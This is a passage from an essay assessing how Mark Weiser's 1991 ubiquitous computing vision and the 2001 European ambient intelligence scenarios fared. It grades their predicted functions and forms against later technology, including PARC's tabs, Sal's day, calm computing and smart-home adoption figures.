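Weiser said only that such displays "should certainly be available" and would probably be expensive. By 2011 several universities had tiled monitors together into walls with more pixels than that, so on a lenient reading the prediction could count as correct. Single screens with that many pixels came late. Sharp's 85-inch television of 2015 had 33 million pixels and cost about 16 million yen. A density of 80 pixels per inch is now ordinary. A 55-inch 4K television has almost exactly that, but it has only 8 million pixels because it is only four feet wide.

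### Networks

The low-power radio looks like Weiser's most accurate prediction. The IEEE, the engineering association behind many network standards, approved the 802.15.4 standard in May 2003 and published it that October. This first version had a top speed of 250,000 bits per second and was meant for short-range radio with low power and low complexity (IEEE, 2003). The IEEE was still revising the standard in 2020, for devices with "no battery or very limited battery consumption" (IEEE, 2020).

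The match is less impressive for three reasons. PARC's pads had a radio that ran at 250,000 bits per second by 1993, so Weiser may have taken the number from his colleagues' designs and predicted that somebody would sell the equivalent. He also promised that speed "to each station", whereas devices on an 802.15.4 channel share it. Finally, he said it would happen "eventually", which set no deadline.

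The gigabit claim was even easier to get right, because such networks already existed in 1991 and Weiser said only that they would get cheaper. The IEEE approved a gigabit standard for ordinary office copper cable in 1999, and new PCs commonly had gigabit ports by the mid-2000s.

### Was he right about what would be hard?

Weiser gave reasons for his warning that software and networks would be harder than processors and displays. Operating systems were designed for a computer whose parts stay the same while it runs, but tabs and pads would come and go all day, and nobody could shut down every machine in a room to install a program. Display software was designed for programs that stay on the screen where they started. He also wrote that joining wired to wireless networks "resists solution".

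That last problem was hard because routers read the first part of an internet address to find the network a machine belongs to. In the early 1990s Xerox had network 13 and Stanford had network 36. If someone carried a machine from PARC to Stanford and kept its address, its messages still went to PARC. If the machine took a new address, its open connections broke, because the programs at both ends were written for addresses that don't change. Weiser concluded that engineers needed new protocols for machines that move.

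Engineers did design such protocols, but most people got mobility more crudely. Wireless base stations relay traffic to and from the wired network, and when a phone leaves the house and switches to the cellular network, its apps mostly reconnect. Weiser also complained that a mobile device would need three kinds of network connection, and that nobody had invented a single kind to replace them. Nobody has done so since, and a phone in 2026 still has separate radios for short range, for the building and for the city, but chips became so cheap that this hardly matters. Weiser was right that the network problem was difficult, but he underestimated how far cheap hardware could get around it.

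Weiser's warning about software was more accurate. In 2002 Want and colleagues counted wireless networking among the decade's four most notable hardware improvements, but found software "too monolithic and stovepiped", meaning that each program came as one large block tied to its own equipment. *Beyond Prototypes* (2002) judged that many aspects of the vision looked as futuristic as they had in 1991, partly for social reasons. The two articles appeared in the same magazine issue on Weiser's legacy, so their opinions may not be independent. Weiser's suggested remedy, very small operating-system kernels, had mixed success. Apple built the core of its phone software partly from Mach, a system by one of the researchers he named, but combined it with a large conventional kernel.

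### Why components are easier to predict than products

A component trend tracks a single number that many companies measure in the same way for decades and, as with Moore's law, use to plan their factories. Forecasting errors also matter less when growth is fast. A forecast of speed that is too high by a factor of two comes true about a year and a half late if speed grows by 60% a year, but more than seven years late if it grows by 10%. This explains much of why Weiser was nearly on time with processors but off by about a decade with batteries, even though he used much the same method for both.

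Hardware trends can still slow or stop. In March 2000 Diefendorff expected clock speeds to keep rising 60% a year for at least the next couple of years. He was sensible not to extend the forecast further, because ten more years at that rate would have meant 110 GHz. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that clock speeds had stalled, mainly because faster chips used too much power, and treated a 4.7 GHz processor as a possible exception. Growth in storage capacity also slowed. Want and colleagues calculated that if disk capacity kept doubling every year, people would carry a terabyte in a device the size of a Microdrive by about 2012. One-terabyte memory cards went on sale in 2019.

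A product can't be built until its last component is ready. If a tablet depends on five parts, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2000, the chance that all five are ready by then is only 33%. Improving one part can also make another worse. A faster processor needs a bigger battery, which adds weight. Want and colleagues thought that size, energy and the user interface would stay difficult because of such conflicts.

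A device with good enough parts can still fail if people don't want it. Want and colleagues list several pen-operated machines from the 1990s that failed, including the EO, the Casio Zoomer and Apple's Newton, and argue that their benefits didn't justify their cost. The Palm Pilot succeeded later in the decade. It was smaller and lighter, which one might have predicted from hardware trends, but it also did only a few simple things and copied its data to a PC at the press of one button.

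## Did computers fade into the background?

Weiser wanted computers to be so numerous and ordinary that nobody would care which one they picked up or notice they were using one. He hoped people would outgrow machines like the Palm Pilot, which belonged to one person and went wherever that person went. In one sense he was wrong, because in 2026 people carry a phone everywhere and look at it often, but they use it to do much of what he described.

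### What PARC built

The smallest machines, the tabs, grew out of the active badge, a clip-on device about the size of an employee's identity card that was first developed at Olivetti's research laboratory in Cambridge. The badge broadcast its wearer's identity by infrared to receivers around the building. Weiser reported that at PARC, doors opened only to the right badge, rooms greeted people by name, telephone calls could follow people from room to room, and terminals fetched the preferences of whoever sat down at them. A tab added a small screen. Someone could shrink a window onto a tab instead of shrinking it to an icon, and could take a project to a colleague's office by gathering up its tabs.

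Weiser described pads as an antidote to overlapping windows. A computer screen of the time offered a "desk" of about nine inches by eleven, and he wanted people to spread many pads over a real desk instead. On the boards, people wrote with electronic chalk that worked by touch or from a distance. Groups in different places, in one case on opposite sides of the Atlantic, drew on the same image together. One program changed the notices on a board to suit the badge wearers looking at it.

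The figure of hundreds of computers per room came from counting the things in a room that already carry writing, such as labels, wall notes and the spines of books. Weiser thought a room might have more than 100 such things the size of a tab, 10 or 20 the size of a pad and one or two the size of a board. In a 1993 article for computer scientists, he set similar numbers as the goal for each person in an office. He calculated that a hundred portable machines per office, each sending 256,000 bits per second, would need a gigabit connection for every 40 offices. By the end of 1992, PARC itself had built only 22 pads, over three generations of the design.

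### Why a pad that people carry "is a failure"

Weiser wanted pads to be like scrap paper, with no identity or importance of their own. Nobody carries scrap paper from one meeting to the next, because there will be some in the next room. If people have to carry a pad, either the next room has none or their own pad holds something the others lack, and in both cases computing is still scarcer than paper. Weiser's remark that such a pad "is a failure" is therefore a test of the surroundings more than of the device.

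A modern tablet fails this test, although its screen is better than the one Weiser asked for. It has a passcode, an account and an owner who travels with it. The phone is even more personal. In 1993 Weiser wrote that he didn't see the tab as a personal computer either, and he expected many of them to be active at once, so it is hard to defend his prediction by calling the phone a large tab, even though people at PARC did wear badges and tabs.

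The closest thing to a scrap computer may be a laptop from a school's shared trolley. A pupil takes any machine, signs in and finds yesterday's work, because an online account stores it. The account does roughly what Weiser wanted badges to do. Few adults who can afford their own computer work this way.

*The Broken Dream of Pervasive Sentient Ambient Calm Invisible Ubiquitous Computing* (Aylett and Quigley, 2015) blamed the industry, arguing that manufacturers would rather sell someone several devices than let people share one. It also argued that prices stay fairly constant while buyers get more computer for the money. Adjusted for inflation, an Apple II cost about £2,400 in 1977, similar to the price of a high-end MacBook Air. The paper's conclusion that devices would never become cheap was too strong, since Amazon began selling a $50 tablet in 2015 and offered six for the price of five.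 Hardly anyone covered a desk with them, though, so price can't be the whole explanation. Someone with ten tablets also has to charge ten batteries and update ten sets of software. Weiser had already written that nobody could change the batteries every week with several dozen tabs around the office.

Weiser had also noticed that the commercial wireless systems due over the next ten years were designed for one low-speed device per person. Most engineers judged a radio by multiplying its speed by its range. Weiser thought they should maximise the bits per second available in each cubic metre of space, which favours very small cells full of machines. This was sensible engineering advice for crowded rooms, but the industry's plan for one device each better predicted what people would carry.

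### What people did with the tabs

PARC tested the tab on its own staff. *An Overview of the ParcTab Ubiquitous Computing Experiment* (Want, Schilit and colleagues, 1995) describes a device that weighed 215 grams and had three buttons and a touch screen of 128 by 64 pixels. It exchanged infrared signals with a transceiver on the ceiling of each room, which also let the network locate the device. For three months in 1994, the researchers logged how 41 people used it.

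Participants' use totaled 4,871 minutes, or about 1.8 minutes per person per working day. Half of the interactions lasted less than 100 seconds. E-mail was the most popular use, and the weather program came second in the number of times people opened it. All but two participants had expected to use the calendar regularly, but it ranked in the middle, apparently because people already had paper diaries that worked.

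Weiser had hoped for short interactions, since a person could glance at the tab and get back to work. But 1.8 minutes of use a day also suggests that people didn't need it much. Want and colleagues pointed out that the participants were never far from a workstation, and 57% of the use was in people's own offices. The study is also weak evidence about how customers would have behaved, because the participants were few and worked for the laboratory, and some of the use was demonstrations for visitors.

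Many participants in PARC's trial wanted a tab that kept its abilities outside the building, where there were no transceivers and the device could do very little. Want and colleagues also suggested that mobile access to the World Wide Web might prove compelling. So by 1995 the trial was pointing towards something like a smartphone.

### Sal's day, item by item

Sal's day has the same deadline as her foreview mirror, September 2011, and the same grading rules apply.

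In Weiser's article, Sal's alarm clock detects that she is restless and asks if she wants coffee, and she mumbles "yes". Coffee makers with timers are older than the article, and in 2026 the owner of a smart speaker and a connected coffee maker can set up a routine that starts the coffee when the alarm stops. With either, the owner has to plan the coffee in advance. The speaker understands far more than Sal's clock did. Weiser expected household objects with very little intelligence to work together a great deal, but in this case the devices are more intelligent and work together less than he expected.

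In Weiser's scenario, Sal looks through one of her windows and sees electronic trails of her neighbours' comings and goings, which make the street feel cosy. Weiser assumed that privacy conventions would rule out video. Doorbell cameras now record whoever comes to the door, and many families share their locations on a map, but hardly anyone has a map of where their neighbours have been that morning. Aylett and Quigley remarked that such data seems creepier now than it did when Weiser was writing.

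At breakfast Sal wipes a pen over her newspaper's name, date and page number and circles a quotation, and the newspaper sends it to her office. People now copy the text from a website or point a phone's camera at the page. Copying from websites was routine long before 2011. Weiser wrote that most people in Sal's time still preferred to read the news on paper, but most now read it on a screen and so have little use for the pen.

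Sal has also lost the manual for her garage door opener. The manufacturer e-mails her a new one, along with a way to make the old one beep from behind some boxes. Manuals are now so easy to download that few people would bother to look for a lost one, but people do use beeping tags to find keys and luggage. Radio key finders were on sale before 2011, though they became common only after companies such as Tile and Apple sold tags that work with a phone. A small, cheap tag on an object that has no computer of its own is probably the closest successor to PARC's tab, although the owner now buys and attaches it, whereas in the story the manufacturer supplies it.

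At work, Sal and her colleague Joe share a virtual office. They discuss a document on her wall, and she circles a word on a pad to show him which she means. By 2011 anyone with a browser and a headset could do this, usually with everything on one screen. Sal also keeps miniature copies of Joe's screens in the corner of her desk, which hardly anyone does. The nearest common equivalent is the coloured dot beside a colleague's name in a chat program.

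Joe then mentions a woman called Mary, whom Sal can't remember. Sal searches for meetings in the past two weeks with more than six people she hadn't met with before, and finds Mary's name and some biographical details. In 2026 a calendar lists who was invited, online meeting software records who joined, and an AI assistant with access to both can answer a question like Sal's. Meetings in ordinary rooms usually leave no record of who came, which Weiser's badges would have provided.

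| Item | Function | Form | Function by 2011 | What people mostly use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock offers coffee | Partial | Partial | Partial | A timer or a routine they set up |
| Trails of neighbours | Miss | Miss | Miss | Doorbell cameras, family location maps |
| Pen captures a quotation | Hit | Miss | Hit | Copying text, a phone camera |
| Lost object beeps | Hit | Hit | Partial | Tags on keys and bags |
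| Office machines log her in | Partial | Miss | Miss | A face, a fingerprint or a password |
| Weather in the window | Hit | Miss | Hit | A phone |
| Signal for fresh coffee at work | Miss | Miss | Miss | Walking to the machine |
| Miniatures of Joe's screens | Miss | Miss | Miss | A coloured dot in a chat program |
| Talking over a document | Hit | Partial | Hit | A call and a shared file |
| Search for Mary | Partial | Miss | Partial | Calendars and networking sites |

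Four of the ten predicted functions came true, but only one of the predicted forms did. A stricter grader might not count the beeping tag, because Sal's was attached to a manual, and a more lenient one might give partial credit for the doorbell cameras.

Weiser meant the three functions that missed completely (the neighbours' trails, the coffee signal and Joe's miniature screens) to sit at the edge of Sal's attention. Most of the hits are things she does on purpose, such as circling a quotation or discussing a paragraph. The weather is the exception, as people do take it in at a glance. Perhaps people don't value background information enough to set up a display for it. But two of the three would also require other people to broadcast what they are doing all day, and the displays may have failed for that reason instead.

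PARC's badges fared much like Sal's gadgets. Doors that open with a badge are common in offices. Calls also reach people wherever they are, but only because people carry their phones, so the building doesn't need to track which room they are in.

### A walk in the woods

Weiser predicted that ubiquitous computers would help people overcome information overload and make using a computer as refreshing as a walk in the woods. He also thought they might mean the decline of the computer addict. He argued that a wood contains more information than any computer system, yet people find it relaxing, so the amount of information can't be what makes computers tiring. He blamed machines that force people to enter the machine's world. *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1996) added that putting computers throughout the world would require a new, calm approach to design.

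Office computing doesn't look calm in figures from 2025. Microsoft's *Breaking Down the Infinite Workday* reports, from usage records, that a meeting, e-mail or notification interrupts the average user of its office software every two minutes. In Microsoft's survey of more than 31,000 people in 31 countries, 48% of employees called their work chaotic and fragmented. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Workers Trapped in Infinite Workday Cycle, Microsoft Study Says*, the average employee receives 117 e-mails and 153 chat messages a day.

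Those 270 messages, spread over eight hours, would arrive one every 107 seconds, which is close to the interval Microsoft reports. But not every message is an interruption, since many people read their e-mail in batches and some turn notifications off. On the other hand, the count leaves out anything other companies' apps send to people's phones. Microsoft also sells AI tools that it promotes as a remedy for overload. The figures are good evidence that office workers receive a lot of messages, but weaker evidence of how often they lose concentration. Without a matching figure from 1991, they can't establish how much worse things have become.

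Weiser wrongly forecast that the kind of computers he described would become dominant. He also said that overload would ease if people had such computers, and the figures don't strictly refute this because people never got them. PARC's tabs demanded little attention, but this was partly because people ignored them and used them for less than two minutes a day.

Weiser's claim about addiction is easy to misread today, because by computer addicts he meant people fascinated by the machine itself. He compared them to the hobbyists who tinkered with crystal radio sets in the 1910s and 1920s and became rare once good radios were everywhere. He was largely right about them, in that most people who spend hours on a phone have no interest in how it works. But he didn't discuss the possibility that people would lose interest in the machine and still use it all day.

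Weiser's idea of invisibility has the same gap. He held that a technology disappears once people know it so well that they stop being aware of it, as they do with street signs. *White Noise from the White Goods?* (Urquhart, 2018) cites research in which smart thermostats became mundane over time if they worked properly. By this standard the phone has disappeared too, since people type on it without thinking about typing. But a street sign takes only a moment of attention, while a novel can keep someone up until three in the morning without their noticing the paper and ink. Weiser reasoned as if the machine itself were the main distraction, whereas on a phone the distraction is mostly what people read and watch.

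### The case that it came true

Several researchers nevertheless think Weiser was basically right. Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026), in *Somewhere Over the Desktop*, judged that his prediction "has mostly come true" because people carry computation everywhere, though in one personal device rather than scattered tabs and pads. Abowd argued in 2012 that ubiquitous computing no longer made sense as a niche research topic because it had spread across most of computing. In *Beyond Weiser* (2016), he named three technologies that would define its successor: the cloud, the crowd and a "shroud" of devices connecting the physical and digital worlds.

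The cloud is good evidence that computers did fade into the background. Weiser wanted people to be able to call up their work on any terminal, and someone can now start a document on a laptop and finish it on a borrowed machine. Embedded processors are weaker evidence. A car in 2026 contains dozens of computers that its driver never thinks about, much like the 22 motors in Weiser's example, but he wrote in 1991 that light switches, thermostats, stereos and ovens already had computers in them. He predicted that such machines would all join a network, and only some of them have.

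Bell and Dourish found their examples outside the United States. Singapore's government published a plan for an "intelligent island" about six months after Weiser's article. By the end of 2004, 92% of Singapore's population had a mobile phone. People called a taxi by texting a code for their location. Since 1998, an electronic system had charged drivers for entering the business district, using a unit in each car, a smart card and short-range radio. In Korea, 72% of households had an internet connection, and in 2004 the government announced a plan to make the country a "ubiquitous society" by 2010.

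The road charge is the closest of these to what Weiser had in mind. Computers in the car and at the roadside settle the payment while the driver drives, although drivers do watch the price boards to choose a route. Korea's gaming parlours, called PC bangs, also fit in one respect, because customers use whichever of the 20 to 200 machines is free. A quarter of Korean internet users went to such places, although most also went online at home. But a room full of people absorbed in online games is hardly calm. Many people also used a personal device even with other computers nearby. Among Koreans who used the internet on a mobile device, 40% did so at home and only 30% on the move.

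### The case that it didn't

Aylett and Quigley replied that computers being ubiquitous is not the same as ubiquitous computing. They called the mobile phone the opposite of what Weiser wanted, because he had objected to this kind of machine. They found it odd that researchers who had spent twenty years trying to build something else counted the phone among their successes. Their article is deliberately rude and partly a joke, but this argument is sound, because if a phone counts as ubiquitous computing, it is hard to think of any popular small computer that wouldn't have counted.

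Aylett and Quigley were less fair to Bell and Dourish, who never claimed that the machines had become invisible and had described them as highly visible and branded, though perhaps unremarkable to their users. Aylett and Quigley did find a real weakness in Bell and Dourish's count of papers that looked towards a future just around the corner. They checked 12 papers from a general HCI conference in 2014 and found similar language in five (42%), compared with 47% of the ubiquitous computing papers in the original count. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that engineers in general may write this way.

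Aylett and Quigley's main example of what went wrong was airports. In the European scenario, Maria strolls through immigration, but real passengers watch a screen for a gate number that appears at the last moment. They joked that, judging by its departure board, one British airport considered advertising exactly twenty times more important than flight information. They argued that airports have no commercial reason to keep passengers calm.

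Much of the disagreement is about what Weiser's "dominant mode of computer access" means. Hidden computers are dominant by number of processors, but they may already have been in 1991. People spend more hours and do more of their tasks on phones and laptops, which they own individually and look at directly. Measuring use fits the word "access" better, and by that measure the forecast had not come true by 2011 or by 2026.

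### Was calm the wrong goal?

In *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006), the HCI researcher Yvonne Rogers argued that the field should stop trying to make computers fade into the background, partly because it was too hard. To inform or help people at the right moment without bothering them, a computer has to work out what they are doing and what they want. Studies of the daily lives of people ranging from Alzheimer's patients to busy professionals had found that this depends on details too subtle and changeable for the available models. IBM's BlueEyes project had set out to build computers that could see and feel like people, and one of its published achievements was a television that turned on when someone made eye contact with it. Rogers imagined it coming on whenever someone looked up from a book to think. She expected such systems to work only in highly constrained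 settings.

Rogers also objected that success might be worse than failure. She compared Sal to a Victorian aristocrat whose servants are invisible to her, and asked whether people would become worse at learning, remembering and thinking if their surroundings did it for them. She wanted "proactive people" instead of proactive computers. In one of her examples, the Ambient Wood, children explored a woodland with wireless devices that played the sounds of biological processes and showed images of organisms. The designers wanted the children to stop and wonder about what they found. Rogers admitted that children can be very creative with a cardboard box, and that many such projects had needed a lot of equipment and researchers' time.

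Aylett and Quigley thought that Rogers had confused calm with automation. Sal's clock asks before making coffee, and Weiser and Brown wanted people to remain "serene and in control". Weiser's 1993 article supports this reading. He wrote that you can lift a heavy object by calling a strong assistant, or by becoming stronger without noticing and lifting it yourself. He said that most work on better computers aimed at the first and ubiquitous computing at the second, which is close to what Rogers wanted. Still, some of his examples rely on inference, such as the diary that writes itself, so her criticism partly applies to him.

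In the twenty years since 2006, computers have become far better at understanding speech and language, which makes the difficulty she described less of an obstacle but her worry about people's own abilities more pressing. She also expected mobile devices with sensors on the body to help people change their habits, and fitness watches now do this for many people. A watch that taps its owner's wrist as a reminder to stand up engages them, in roughly her sense, by interrupting them.

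## Did the smart home of the scenarios get built?

Rooms in the European scenarios of 2001 have to do far more than Weiser's rooms do. Maria's hotel room has to identify her and her preferred temperature. Ducatel and colleagues set their four stories in 2010 and expected the products to reach the market around that year, but they also wrote that the stories "are not predictions". Times Higher Education (2002) nonetheless wrote that one story "predicts what life could be like" for Dimitrios. A grader can treat the stories, like Sal's day, as speculation about what would be available by a set date.

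Some later accounts changed the stories. In *Ubicomp Systems at 20*, Cáceres and Friday (2012) asked why the visions had not come true after twenty years. They wrote that Maria's surroundings identify her as she walks through airport security, but in the original her own wrist device identifies her at immigration. They also wrote that Carmen's software agents pay for a taxi, but in the original she shares a car with a stranger who is driving her way. An app that summons a professional driver therefore matches their version of Carmen's story better than the original.

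### Fifteen claims from the four stories

| Story | Claim | Function | Form | Function by 2010 | What people mostly use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Passes immigration without stopping | Partial | Miss | Partial | Gates that compare a face with a passport |
| Maria | Hire car opens as she approaches | Partial | Miss | Partial | A key or a phone app |
| Maria | Hotel room adopts her settings | Miss | Miss | Miss | A thermostat and a remote control |
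| Maria | Only urgent messages reach her | Hit | Miss | Partial | Phone settings |
| Maria | Heart monitor tells her to rest | Hit | Hit | Miss | A watch |
| Dimitrios | Software answers calls in his voice | Partial | Miss | Miss | A phone that asks callers what they want |
| Dimitrios | Live translation of his son's video call | Hit | Miss | Miss | A phone or laptop |
| Carmen | Software finds a ride and pays for it | Hit | Miss | Miss | A phone app |
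| Carmen | Car suggests ways around a jam | Hit | Partial | Hit | A phone or dashboard |
| Carmen | Fridge lists missing ingredients | Partial | Partial | Miss | A list on a phone |
| Carmen | Shopping waits in a locked box | Hit | Hit | Partial | A phone app and a parcel locker |
| Carmen | Car pays a toll as it drives | Hit | Hit | Hit | A tag or a number-plate camera |
| Carmen | Car detects an approaching cyclist | Partial | Hit | Miss | Sensors in newer cars |
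| Carmen | City slows all engines in smog | Miss | Miss | Miss | Speed limits |
| Annette | Room tutors each student and plans the day | Partial | Miss | Miss | A chatbot on a laptop |

Seven of the fifteen functions came true, but only two of them by 2010, and only four claims got the form right. A phone now performs at least part of eight of the fifteen functions. Ducatel and colleagues expected almost the opposite. In Dimitrios's story, few people still carry a mobile terminal, because cafeterias and other public places have screens anyone can use. Weiser had made the same mistake when he expected people to use whatever pads were nearby instead of carrying their own.

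In 2012 Cáceres and Friday couldn't imagine anyone trusting a technology to let people through airport security without close scrutiny. Several airports already had automated gates for immigration, which was an easier case because a gate only has to match one face to one passport. Passengers still stop at these gates and look into a camera, though Dubai's airport has a corridor that identifies registered travellers as they walk.

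Dimitrios's double is further from what people have. Google's and Apple's phones can ask a caller's name and reason for calling, but they don't imitate the owner, who decides whether to pick up. Ducatel and colleagues placed this story in the nearer term, but they wrote in an annex that the speech recognition it needed, which had to work in everyday noise, was "not expected by 2010".

Ducatel and colleagues thought Carmen's story was further off, because it seemed to need networks of sensors and heavy investment in roads and cars. It did better than they expected, largely because drivers' phones report their own position and speed, so traffic services didn't have to wait for cities to install beacons. The system that slows every engine when the air is bad would have needed a government to impose it, and none did. Ducatel and colleagues had themselves wondered whether the story contained too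 much "social engineering". By a strict standard, Carmen's ride might also be only a partial hit, since most people who use ride apps travel with someone who drives for money, and few share a commute.

Ducatel and colleagues also expected intelligent surroundings to appear first in "oases" such as airports and hotels, with perhaps only basic phone coverage in between. They were right that coverage would be patchy, but mobile networks elsewhere became so good that travellers had little need of the oases.

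### Why a responsive room is hard to build

The hotel room is the clearest failed prediction, although nothing in it looks difficult. Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang (2014) listed basic sensing and appliance control among the problems that smart-home researchers had already dealt with, so sensors and switches were not the main obstacle. But a room that turns down the lights when a guest falls asleep may need more than basic sensing and control.

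The room first has to detect that the guest is asleep, and a motion sensor can't tell a sleeper from someone reading quietly. *At Home with Ubiquitous Computing* (Edwards and Grinter, 2001) gives an office example of how such errors build up. A system detects a badge and assumes that its owner is in the room. It finds several people there and assumes they are holding a meeting. It then assumes that they want to share their notes, and shares them. If each of these four steps is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only 66% of the time. A badge left on a desk does harm only when the system acts on the assumption that its owner is there.

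Location is another source of uncertainty. By 2012 a phone could find its position outdoors to within a few tens of metres, accurate enough for traffic warnings and for meeting a driver. A smart room has to detect who is in the bed and who is at the desk, and Cáceres and Friday reported that such precise positioning was still difficult and expensive indoors. Microsoft's EasyLiving project needed a detailed three-dimensional model of the room before it could put content in a sensible place. This helps explain why Maria's room was not built, although the technology in Carmen's street scenario was.

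Next, the room's software has to find the lights. Guests bring their own devices, batteries run down, and the hotel replaces a lamp with a different model. Such changes are occasional in most computer networks but constant in a responsive room, so the software has to treat a lost connection as normal. It also has to work with devices that didn't exist when it was written. Cáceres and Friday called this "a fascinating unsolved challenge".

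Even if one hotel solves these problems, its program won't run in the hotel next door. Cáceres and Friday found that nobody could write a portable application for such rooms, because there was no common software layer to run it on and no company selling one. Ten years earlier, two other researchers had asked what the equivalent of a beginner's first program would be for a room full of computers. Cáceres and Friday thought the field was no closer to an answer. Ducatel's experts had considered common platforms essential and expected them around 2003 or 2004.

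Someone also has to install and maintain equipment in every room. Cloud computing can store a guest's preferences, but it can't dim a lamp that has no connected switch. To reduce the equipment needed, some researchers attached one sensor to a house's mains wiring or plumbing and used machine learning to recognise which appliance or tap was in use. This can reveal what people are doing, but it doesn't control the lights. Cáceres and Friday left open who would pay for the remaining equipment.

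Finally, Maria is alone in her room. If her husband were there and wanted to read, the room could be set for only one of them. Cáceres and Friday complained that researchers had systematically neglected groups, although people almost always share such spaces. Better sensors wouldn't help much, because a system could detect exactly what both people want and still be unable to satisfy them both. Edwards and Grinter described a study in which families settled arguments over the television by buying another one or by making the existing one easier to move. People settle such arguments with phones and headphones in much the same way.

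A phone avoids most of these difficulties. It usually has one user, its sensors and screen stay the same from day to day, and the owner pays for it. From 2008, app stores also gave programmers a common platform with millions of customers.

### What the laboratories tried

Several laboratories built the missing software layer. Gaia, at the University of Illinois, separated applications from the rooms they ran in, so that researchers could write a program once and use it in several rooms. They once linked it to a laboratory at Keio University in Japan. When devices changed, Gaia could adjust how the devices communicated, how the application worked and which devices it used. MIT's Oxygen assembled a service automatically from compatible components and reassembled it after a failure.

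Devices in Stanford's Interactive Workspaces posted messages to a shared pool and picked out the relevant ones, so they didn't need direct links to each other. Users could rewrite messages on the way, for example to make a new device respond to an old one's button.

Of the four projects, HP's Cooltown left the least to software. It gave physical objects web addresses, and people chose when to open one and tried again if nothing happened. Cooltown also most resembles something that became widespread, since scanning a QR code on a restaurant table with a phone works in much the same way. Gaia and Oxygen were designed to hide failures from people, which is harder, and they remained research systems.

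### Seven obstacles predicted in 2001

In 2001, Keith Edwards and Rebecca Grinter of PARC, Weiser's old laboratory, published a rare forecast of what would go wrong. Their paper listed seven challenges that designers would have to overcome before smart homes could become real.

| Challenge | What Edwards and Grinter expected | Does it still bind in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The accidentally smart home | People add devices one at a time and can't tell how they interact | Yes |
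| Impromptu interoperability | Devices fail to work together unless their makers planned for it | Partly, less for common types |
| No systems administrator | Nobody at home can or wants to run a complex system | Partly, since companies do some of it remotely |
| Designing for domestic use | Designers misjudge household routines | Yes |
| Social implications | Devices change housework, parenting and privacy | Yes |
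| Reliability | People expect appliances not to crash | Partly |
| Inference from ambiguous evidence | Systems guess wrongly what people want | Yes, but much less for spoken requests |

Edwards and Grinter illustrated the first challenge with a couple who come downstairs for coffee and a radio programme. Their speakers are silent because the neighbours' new wireless speakers have connected to the couple's stereo and are waking the neighbours with the programme. With wires, anyone could have seen what had happened. This accident is now uncommon because most devices ask for a code or a button press before they connect, and they had mentioned security keys as a possible fix. But the general problem remains. The market research firm Parks Associates reports in *The Intelligent Home* that American households with more devices add further apps and assistants instead of bringing the devices together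 under one control.

Edwards and Grinter suggested handling administration as the telephone network did, by keeping the complicated equipment outside the home. Four years later, *The Work to Make a Home Network Work* (Grinter, Edwards and colleagues, 2005), a study of households with complex networks, found that the networks took significant effort to run. Manufacturers have since moved much of the work to their own servers, and they update devices over the internet. The owner still has to manage the accounts and reconnect the devices after changing the Wi-Fi password.

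Software updates have had a mixed effect on reliability. Edwards and Grinter argued that appliances were dependable partly because recalling them was expensive. They compared the home with a telephone exchange designed to work 99.9999% of the time, which allows about half a minute of failure a year. When a company can repair a washing machine's software remotely, it has less reason to make the machine reliable before selling it. Urquhart collected early failures, including a thermostat fault that turned off some owners' heating. RedTech reported that about 60% of smart-speaker users had playback errors, citing research by Britain's media regulator, Ofcom. The figure doesn't show how often users had these errors, and occasional ones would be tolerable.

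For the fourth challenge, their best evidence was historical. Telephone companies at first thought chatting was not a proper use of the telephone. Around 1900, some wealthy households had electric rails in the floor for "electricity girls", who wore metal shoes and lamps and lit the way for party guests. The fifth challenge concerned consequences that even a study of household routines might miss. Washing machines made each wash easier, but together with hot water and indoor bathrooms they raised standards of cleanliness, so it is unclear whether women's work at home fell. Smart locks and cameras have also had side effects. In a study Urquhart cites, parents found it convenient to see when their teenagers came and went, but the monitoring affected trust between them.

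The seven predictions did well, but some could hardly have failed, since they have no dates and almost any household technology will have social implications. Perhaps the riskiest prediction was that standards would not be enough because nobody can write one in advance for every kind of device.

### What people bought

In 2026, 49% of American households with internet access own at least one core smart-home product, according to Parks Associates. The 2010 deadline was much too early. Ragusa's *Research Shows Continued Growth In Smart Home Market* put the firm's figure at 19% of broadband households at the end of 2015, and it was presumably lower in 2010. Growth has slowed since the start of 2024, when Parks Associates' *Survey* put ownership at 45%.

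Owning one smart product is weak evidence that a household has the smart home of the scenarios. Parks Associates counts 20 million households with only one or two devices, which typically solve a single problem, and 26 million with six or more. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) found that 35% of American adults had a smart speaker, 18% a smart doorbell, 13% a robot vacuum and 11% a smart thermostat. Pew counted doorbells, vacuums and thermostats only if their owners thought they had AI features, so it may have missed some. Parks Associates reports a higher figure for speakers, about half of internet households, partly because it counts households rather than adults and includes smart displays.

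Europe, where the scenarios came from, is similar. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) reports that in 2024, 70% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union used an internet-connected device other than a computer or phone. The most common was a connected television, used by 58%. Only 14% used a connected system to manage energy at home, 13% a connected appliance such as Carmen's fridge, and 12% connected home security. Among people who had never used any such device, 41% said they didn't need one, while only 9% mentioned cost and 8% privacy.

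People use smart speakers mainly for simple requests. In an Adobe survey reported by Fortune (2018), 70% of owners played music and 64% asked about the weather. Almost a third controlled other devices in the home, according to 9to5Mac's *Almost a third of smart speaker owners*. Newer uses are also modest. EMARKETER's *Smart speakers’ next growth opportunity is health* (2026) reports that 34% of owners set health reminders, such as when to take medicine, up from 21% two years earlier. In each case the owner asks for something, so the speaker doesn't need to sense what is happening in the room.

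Ducatel and colleagues warned against ending up with "a proliferation of electronic devices with IP addresses" instead of a coherent whole. Their phrase is a fair description of most smart homes in 2026. Parks Associates' *19% of Smart Home Device Owners Pay for Subscription Service* (2026) found dedicated hubs, the boxes that connect devices, in only 5% of American internet households, though some speakers now do the same job.

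### Matter and language models

Matter, a standard backed by Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung, is the industry's main attempt to make one company's devices work with another company's controls. It arrived in 2022, about eighteen years later than Ducatel's experts had expected something like it. It has developed much as Edwards and Grinter would have expected, with a separate definition for each type of device. The first version covered lights, locks and thermostats. Fridges and robot vacuums followed in 2023, and cameras only in 2025.

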